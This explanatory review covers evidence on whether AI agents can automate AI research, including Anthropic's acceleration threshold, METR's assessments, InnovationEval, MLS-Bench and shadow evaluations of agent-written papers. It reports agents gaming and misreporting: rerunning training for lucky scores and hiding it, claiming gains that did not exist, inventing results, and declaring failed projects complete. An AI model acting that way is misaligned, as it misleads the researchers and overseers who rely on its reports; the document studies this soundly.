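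Anthropic tried to measure research judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

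Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so a model could win with an ordinary suggestion, and the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The comparison between models is more informative, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a Claude judge may favor suggestions that resemble its own. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation already under way. Anthropic still leaves it to people to decide whether an investigation is worth starting. It says people have an advantage "for now" in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. One employee said that "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them".

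That employee listed evaluation as one of the models' jobs, while Anthropic lists deciding which results to trust as one of the human jobs. These statements conflict if "evaluate" includes interpreting the results, but not if it only means running the tests and collecting the numbers.

Anthropic's later post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that AI developers regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the agents. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, which is similar to a score of 4 on Epoch AI's scale. For example,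 Claude might diagnose, repair and test a broken pipeline, then ask an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

The index weights each task by the time a person would spend on it and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Weighting by time makes the total easy to read as a share of labor, but it gives little weight to short decisions with large consequences. If a team takes one day to choose its next project and three months to carry it out, an AI that did everything except choose would lead almost 99 percent of the work by this measure.

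### Has Anthropic's research doubled its pace?

OpenAI's two goals each describe a job, first an intern and then a researcher, whereas Anthropic's main threshold for automated research is a rate of progress. The threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

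A threshold of this kind avoids some problems of counting code or agent-hours, because useless activity doesn't make the next model better. But knowing when a company has crossed the threshold is still hard. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

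In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

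Cotra drew this conclusion mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its public estimate uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

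The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That view is arguable from public models alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks.

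The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speedup in October 2026 to AI assistance, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was able to disclose that the redactions had affected its conclusions, which makes its assessment more credible than a company's figures alone.

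Staff surveys can't supply the missing evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

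Even an accurate answer of "four times as much" wouldn't mean that AI progress had quadrupled. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and improvements that make better use of it. Suppose each used to add one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If compute still adds one unit, the improvements must add three to bring the total to four, so they have to arrive three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute is fixed, then

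speed of improvements ∝ √labor

and a threefold speedup takes nine times the labor. With other plausible numbers, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Allowing for ideas that become harder to find, Cotra ends up at roughly ten, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the agreement is weak support because the staff reports have the same problems as the surveys.

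Benchmarks also limit what we can infer about research skills from the doubling. METR's estimate mostly covers well-specified tasks, where agents were already strongest. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on those tasks without improving as fast at choosing projects. A doubling also doesn't require AI to do research alone. Globaia's summary of METR's findings attributes the speedup mainly to AI helping researchers. AI working alone could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

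## Can agents invent a new machine learning method?

Any change that improves the score counts in a speedrun, so an agent can do well by combining techniques it already knows. To see whether agents can invent a technique, researchers can take a recently published method, give an agent the problem it solves, and check whether the agent finds anything as good. Epoch AI built a test of this kind, InnovationEval, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results.

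GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. (Post-training is the later stages of training, in which a model that can already predict text learns to solve problems or follow instructions.) Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI processor) and worked in a sandbox without internet access. The agents thought of techniques, implemented them, ran the experiments and interpreted the results until they succeeded or gave up. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper that neither model had seen.

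### How the human method works

SDPO addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a model tries a programming problem eight times, and two of its attempts pass the tests. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

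Here the two passing attempts each get an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the six failing attempts each get −0.25. Training makes every token of a passing attempt more likely and every token of a failing one less likely, including the correct parts of a failing program. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Yet a failed program usually produces more information than a zero, such as an error message with a line number. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way for the model to learn from it:

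1. The model answers a question.
2. The model's program runs and produces feedback, for example "division by zero" in line 73. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, that attempt can serve as feedback too.
3. The same model reads the question again together with the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer, but computes how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one.
4. Training moves the model's original probabilities toward these better-informed ones.

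Training one model to imitate another's probabilities is called distillation. In SDPO the teacher and the student are the same model, except that the teacher has seen the feedback. Each token gets its own advantage:

advantage of a token = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one of the paper's examples, a model must write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Tokens in the correct parts of the answer keep about the same probability as before, so their advantage is near zero. If the probability of the "+ 1" that brings n into the range fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage would be log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. Training would therefore correct the mistake and leave the rest of the program alone.

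Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 contest programming problems with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that solved 27.9 percent of them at the start. GRPO raised that share to 41.2 percent and SDPO to 48.8 percent. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

### What the agents produced

Neither agent came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it slowed training significantly, and the baseline could have used that extra time to train for longer. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15 percent. Even this improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, though Fable 5 claimed it did.

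The claim rested on reruns. When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated near-identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Suppose the baseline solves 41.2 percent of problems on average, and an agent adds a technique that has no effect at all. It trains the model six times and gets

40.3, 42.0, 41.1, 39.6, 42.9 and 41.3 percent.

The average is 41.2, the same as the baseline. If the agent reports only the 42.9, its technique appears to gain 1.7 points. SDPO gained 7.6 points on the programming problems, so a useless technique would appear to achieve 22 percent of SDPO's gain, more than Sol's adjusted share. The spread in this example is realistic. Hübotter and colleagues report a standard error of 0.7 points over three runs for one version of SDPO, which implies that single runs vary by about 0.7 × √3 ≈ 1.2 points, as they do here.

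As in the speedruns, the more tries an agent makes, the better its luckiest one looks. Each run also yields several checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way), and an agent can pick the luckiest of those too. Choosing a checkpoint by its score can be legitimate, but the comparison becomes unfair when one method gets more chances than the other. In some comparisons, Hübotter and colleagues also use the best score reached within a time limit, but they do this for both GRPO and SDPO.

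Averaging repeated runs would show how much of a result was luck, but the compute this takes varies enormously. A CIFAR speedrun takes about two seconds, so *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* could measure each solution 200 times. Post-training experiments need far more compute. Some of Hübotter and colleagues' runs took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours each, and the whole InnovationEval budget would cover only 125 runs of that size.

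Both agents' transcripts show they recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work even where their reasoning had drawn on it. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but can't tell how much they reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

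Ignorance of statistics can't be the whole explanation, at least for Fable 5. It did best in the NanoGPT runs, where a single lucky result didn't count as a record. In InnovationEval, the agents wrote their own accounts of the evidence, and people had to check every result to find out that the evidence showed almost nothing.

### When the agents already knew the method

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI could not use these models to test whether they would have invented the method, only whether they could make it work, and none matched the paper's score.

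GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO or say it had built on existing work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short.

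This suggests that agents have trouble both finding a new idea and executing it. The SDPO paper may help explain why. If the teacher is the latest version of the model, accuracy peaks at 36.1 percent, well below GRPO's, and training eventually breaks down. Hübotter and colleagues got 49 to 51 percent by making the teacher change more slowly or keeping it close to the starting model. Someone who implemented the central idea correctly but missed this detail could reasonably conclude that the idea doesn't work.

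A small-scale trial could also mislead. SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and small models are bad at that. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about a fifth the size of the main one, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A researcher who first tested SDPO on that model to save compute would have had good evidence for dropping it.

So the main result of InnovationEval has two possible explanations. Sol and Fable 5 may never have had an idea as good as SDPO, or an agent may have had a promising idea, tested it badly and dropped it. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO despite apparently knowing that it had worked for others, and an agent with an untried idea of its own has even less reason to persist.

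### MLS-Bench

InnovationEval studies one problem in depth, while *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 smaller ones in 12 areas, including language models, robotics, optimization and privacy. In each task, an agent must improve one component of a machine learning system, such as an optimizer or a training objective. The agent can read the complete code of at least three human methods, including the strongest that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. It can edit only that component, and where the task involves the model's design, a size limit stops the agent from winning with a larger model.

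All results go on one scale. For each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50, and a perfect result, where one exists, scores 100. If the human methods range from 60 to 80 percent accuracy, for example, a new method with 90 percent scores 75. Every task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task's score is their geometric mean. A method that scores 80, 80 and 10 therefore gets

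(80 × 80 × 10)^(1/3) = 40

instead of the ordinary average of 57. This makes it hard to hide a failure in one setting behind success in the others.

Each agent could take up to 20 actions, including three tests, before submitting a method. The strongest human methods have average scores below 50 because different methods score best on different measures.

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
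| Strongest human methods | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

An agent that resubmitted the best human method unchanged would have scored about as well as the people did. The agents' lower scores therefore mostly mean that their new methods were worse than ones they could already read. In four of the 12 areas, though, at least one agent beat the human average. The clearest case was optimization and theory, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods 41.3. Opus 4.6 fell furthest behind in trustworthy learning, which includes privacy and resistance to attacks, scoring 27.6 against 45.6 for the human methods.

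Three tests are few for a research project, so Lyu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more attempts and more rounds of experiments on some tasks. Its scores on simpler tasks often rose but soon leveled off, and its scores on a complex deep-learning task stayed below the human method's. The researchers also tried an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best programs found so far. Scores held steady or rose in the two visible settings, but performance worsened in a hidden third setting. Web search and explanations from the original papers brought only modest gains, no larger than those from ordinary refinement.

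In another experiment, on five language-model tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-size tests with a compute budget that an agent could divide among as many as 20 tests, on models from 51 million to 345 million parameters. If compute is proportional to model size times training text, one full-size run uses as much as almost seven runs of the smallest model on the same text. Researchers constantly make this trade between the size and number of tests. Agents did worse with every model except GPT-5.4, even though the extra freedom should have helped. SDPO's failure on a small model shows one way that small-scale tests can go wrong, and the agents may have been poor at judging when to trust them.

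Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at tuning than at inventing, but the evidence depends on the model. They asked the agents for scientific innovation in one prompt and engineering improvements in another. The weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both.

Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Opus 4.6 favored careful tuning and wrote the cleanest code. GPT-5.4 had the most structurally different ideas but overclaimed their novelty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the boldest changes but rarely backed them with a hypothesis. I think the real problem is that the agents' rare new components usually came without any reason why they should help, not that the agents recombined existing ideas.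 SDPO also combines known ideas, distillation and language models' ability to use feedback in a prompt, but Hübotter and colleagues had a reason to expect the combination to work, and they tested the parts separately. When they gave all tokens in an answer the same advantage, as GRPO does, the feedback alone still produced a gain, and token-by-token advantages added more.

### ResearchGym

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) use whole papers, as InnovationEval does, but only five. They chose papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, on topics such as continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones) and reinforcement learning. They removed each paper's new method from its code and left the data, older methods and scoring program in place. To check that the tasks were still solvable, they put the missing methods back and got close to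 the published scores.

An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times, with one processor and up to 24 hours. It beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, by 11.5 percent. On average, it completed 26.5 percent of the subtasks, which mostly test the same method on further datasets. Its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues blame impatience, poor use of time, trouble with parallel experiments, overconfidence in weak hypotheses, and limits on how much text the model could process at once. Newer agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had similar problems. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) also reports impatience and poor resource management in agents of the GPT-5 generation, which struggled with tasks that depended on fragile algorithms.

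The one successful run beat the withheld human method as well as the older ones, in a task about explaining which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. So even an agent from 2025 could sometimes find a better method than one highlighted by a major conference. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the contrast between this run and the average as a gap between capability and reliability.

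### Is this a fair comparison with people?

That single success also shows that a few InnovationEval runs can rule out very little. If an agent matched the human method in one attempt out of 15 on average, two attempts would both fail 87 percent of the time ((14/15)² ≈ 0.87). A company with enough processors could make 15 attempts and keep any success, if it could distinguish it from the lucky reruns.

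All three tests also compare agents with people's best work. Researchers publish the projects that worked, and the test designers picked strong examples of these. SDPO was good enough that *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (April 2026) already builds on it, using GRPO for a model's correct attempts and SDPO for its incorrect ones. Most researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours and no hint would probably not have discovered SDPO either. InnovationEval therefore shows that Sol and Fable 5 couldn't match a published success on demand, but not how they compare with a typical researcher on the same budget.

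It also covers only one target method, from one part of machine learning, and the models given the uncontaminated test are no longer the newest. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier. They plan to expand and repeat the test. Each repeat needs a new paper because later models will have been trained on the old one, which makes it hard to compare generations of models on the same problem.

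Evidence from November 2026 supports the same conclusion, though the tests differ. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) gives agents 12 hours and H100 processors for 25 machine learning research problems and lets them design their own experiments and measures. All five models fell short of its target. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies but had few new ideas.

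If agents were regularly inventing better methods, discovery outside such tests might be speeding up. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR (2026) found that by August, the public record showed a sharp acceleration in discoveries of software vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematical results, but no dramatic acceleration in optimizations. METR adds that AI companies may well be making discoveries they don't disclose. For example, a public count would miss the pretraining insights that Codex reportedly helped generate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

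## Can agents carry out an open-ended research project?

In the speedruns and InnovationEval, a benchmark score showed whether an agent had succeeded. Many research projects start without one, so the researcher has to decide what to measure, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for testing agents on such projects, called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer.

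Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have seen the findings in its training data or find them online. The graders have spent months on the question, so they are much harder to fool than the anonymous conference reviewers who judged other groups' AI-written papers. Conference review is erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that got in.

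### The two questions

Language models have fairly stable styles of behavior, which researchers call personas. The first question was whether researchers can break a persona down into traits and control each trait by changing the model's parameters. Suppose further training on cheerful text turns the parameters θ into θ_cheerful. The difference

d_cheerful = θ_cheerful − θ

is a direction in which the parameters can move. Adding half of it to θ might make the model mildly cheerful, and adding d_cheerful + d_formal might make it both cheerful and formal, provided the two traits don't interfere with each other. The agent had to produce a method, evidence about whether traits combine in this way, and at least one test of a behavior it hadn't trained directly. The main alternative, activation steering, leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's intermediate values while it runs.

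The second question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as patient records. They use rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new rows, but their accuracy can drop without warning when the new data differs from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would work without the new outcomes and go off only if accuracy had dropped. For example, it should not go off if a hospital's patients are getting older but the model predicts just as well for older patients. The design also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

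Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in mid-2026, using an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented processors and full internet access. It could check its spending and the time at any point, and hand work to other copies of itself (subagents). One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. People patched a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no scientific advice.

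David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. Both rejected the agent's work.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

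### The Personas run

Kirgis and colleagues barred the agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent approved the exploration sooner, because agents in pilot runs had committed themselves too early. The agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It explored for five hours, trying one method and dropping the other two after seeing some basic positive results.

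The agent had hoped to show that the traits carry over to behavior it hadn't trained. An early test found no such effect, and the agent gave up the claim within the first ten hours. It then put much more computing into confirming the negative result, repeating the test on Qwen models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3. Africa suspected that the agent's small, partly handwritten training sets were largely to blame for the missing effect, in which case repeating the test on more models would not fix the problem.

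The referee subagent scored the agent's first draft 3 out of 10. The agent then ran the stronger experiments the referee demanded, including one that gave a rival steering method the same training budget. That experiment overturned the paper's main claim. The agent nevertheless reported that it had finished, although the referee still rated the paper below a weak accept. Given another 24 hours, the agent spent nine of them testing a new method on three processors. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the result and stopped, having used just over a third of its model credits.

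### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and found five recurring failures, including poor judgment about what makes research good enough to publish. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results didn't extend to a set of ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about it changes, so the measure partly guaranteed the result.

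The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Part of the negative result is true almost by definition, because if the outcomes change while the patients look the same, an alarm that doesn't use outcomes has nothing to detect. Signals from inside the model could still be useful when the patients change too. The agent's paper instead recommended an alarm that compares the model's average confidence on old and new data, a method Nguyen recognized as already published. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones.

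The agents also lacked creativity once their plans ran into problems. Both reviewers thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. When those failed, the agents needed a better experiment or a new way to frame the question, but they mostly made smaller claims. Africa observed that the Personas hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

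Even without a new idea, a researcher can abandon a failing approach and return to exploring. Both agents did this with single experiments but never with the whole project. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and didn't change direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. It could have given the problem to subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely used subagents to start over, though it used them routinely for other work. The assignment may have contributed to this, because it required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had no good answer.

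Agents' poor awareness of their resources is easier to measure. The TabPFN agent finished with 59 percent of its model credits unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour, perhaps because they learned from text written by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

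Finally, the agents acknowledged their instructions early on but later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the strongest of three outside AI review tools, but one agent never used it.

### What the agents did with bad reviews

The referee subagents never accepted a draft. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a weak reject. Human experts later raised many of the same objections. Africa complained that the traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's referee had called them "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected to drawing a general claim from a few failed signals, and the referee had written that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

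The agents received the right criticism but used it badly. The referee listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. They answered objections to the basic design by adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

This suggests that judging research may be easier for agents than improving it. But both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The agents' referees were also milder than the experts, and the agents might have started over if the referees had called the flaws fatal.

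Newer models may have a similar problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes autonomous projects from October, with Claude Opus 5.5 reviewing the drafts. A critic raised 21 to 26 points per run, and the agent adopted most of them. In one run it accepted that a supposed finding followed from the mathematics alone. In every run, the criticism changed how the agent measured or compared things, but it never changed which question the agent pursued. The questions may have been good enough to keep, so this is weaker evidence of stubbornness than the TabPFN run.

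### Better engineering than expected

Kirgis and colleagues' agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and they needed engineering help only with the scaffold bug. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of the 12 collaborators asked before the main runs had expected this to happen.

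The forecasts were also too pessimistic about the agents' honesty. Seven collaborators expected selective reporting and six expected made-up results, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

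In InnovationEval, by contrast, agents repeated training runs to get lucky scores. The models were different, but the assignment may also help explain the difference in behavior, since InnovationEval gave agents a number to beat, while a shadow evaluation let them write up a failure. Some collaborators argued that settling early for a negative result is close to reward hacking, because it is an easy way to deliver a finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues defined reward hacking more narrowly, requiring the agent to deceive its reviewers with an unsupported result.

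Collaborators did better at predicting the scientific weaknesses. Ten of the 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and seven thought that if the agents failed, the main cause would be a lack of creativity and judgment. The runs still produced a few findings that interested the experts. One involved emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful answers to narrow questions can make it misbehave much more broadly. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect. Africa thought the result was significant, but mainly because it contradicted what researchers in that area would expect.

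### Four attempts with older models

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn an idea into a finished machine learning paper using models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the ideas, planned the experiments and assessed the results. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and most of the text. Three attempts failed, and engineering problems played a much larger part than in the shadow evaluations.

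In one project, on teaching programs to play the card game Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, the coding agent kept reinstalling an abandoned software library even after people told it to use another. In a second project, on planning in unpredictable environments, training completed less than 1 percent of its steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the search method at the center of the idea with a simpler, standard technique. The test was also so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided disaster almost every time, so the results showed little about which was better.

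In the third failure, the agent rebuilt an established system as a baseline but mistakenly fed it zeros instead of the real rewards. The baseline performed 95 percent below published results, and the agent still compared the new method with it. People often make mistakes like the missing rewards, but a researcher who knew the field would probably have stopped on seeing the baseline's score.

The successful project was about detecting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The idea was to ask the model the same thing several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate their entropy:

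H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If five answers include two refusals, two harmful replies and one evasion, H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05. If all five have the same meaning, H = 0. The agents expected a jailbreak to set the model's safety training against its habit of following instructions, which would make the answers vary and raise the entropy.

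In the tests, this detector missed 85 to 98 percent of jailbreaks. An agent responsible for revisions then changed the project from proposing the detector to explaining why it fails. It concluded that a well-trained model refuses in nearly the same words every time, so the entropy is low and the detector classifies the prompt as harmless. This accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the misses. Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers called it a borderline accept.

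The TabPFN agent also turned a failed detector into a negative result. But it claimed that a whole class of detectors was impossible, while the jailbreak paper explains why one detector fails. Still, acceptance at Agents4Science is weak evidence that the jailbreak paper would survive a shadow evaluation. People picked the idea because it looked feasible, noticed degenerate output that the agents missed, and toned down the paper's claims. Trehan and Chopra report that the models often declared success despite obvious failures.

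Agents in the mid-2026 runs had far less trouble with engineering than in these attempts and exaggerated much less, but they were similarly weak at choosing data and tests. That fits the expectation from 2024 that agents would master implementation before judgment. The comparison is loose, though, because the projects, budgets and scaffolds all differed.

### How much can two papers show?

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the shadow evaluations, the median forecast was a 30 percent chance that the agent would get at least a weak accept. At that rate, two independent papers would both fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the result is consistent with the forecast. The evidence is stronger than the number of failures alone suggests, because the scores were well below a weak accept and the logs from both runs contain similar mistakes.

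*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a larger test that supports the same conclusion. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 papers following up on existing research. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished directions from their own work and listed conditions that a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Meeting every condition is a strict standard, and most of the fields were outside machine learning, such as plasma physics and quantum computing. But the integrity failures suggest that the honesty of the two Opus 4.8 runs may not be typical.

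Another objection is that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have biased them. Africa, for example, wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. An agent could miss that point and still do good research. But the main criticisms don't depend on a preference for the experts' own approach. Nguyen pointed out that the TabPFN paper never compared its alarm with the leading methods on real changes in the data. The agents' referees, which hadn't seen the human papers, also made many of the same criticisms as the experts.

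The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause. Cong Lu thinks tighter controls would easily have fixed some of the problems, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. Lu helped create the AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating whole papers. Software can enforce a page limit or restart an agent that stops early, but it is less clear how it would produce a better experiment. The OpenClaw bug also forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory of the project. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the papers were about equally poor, but two runs on different questions aren't enough to confirm that.

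The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the research agents made, and the changes didn't fix the underlying problems.

To check the result with a different model and scaffold, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its native scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped with time and credits left, the software sent it a new review and restarted it. This agent found a dataset with real changes, which the Opus 4.8 agent had largely done without, and it honestly reported a negative result. But it made no original contribution, and its experiments were again too small. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money was spent on trying different hypotheses, leaving little to test the best one at a larger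 scale or write the paper.

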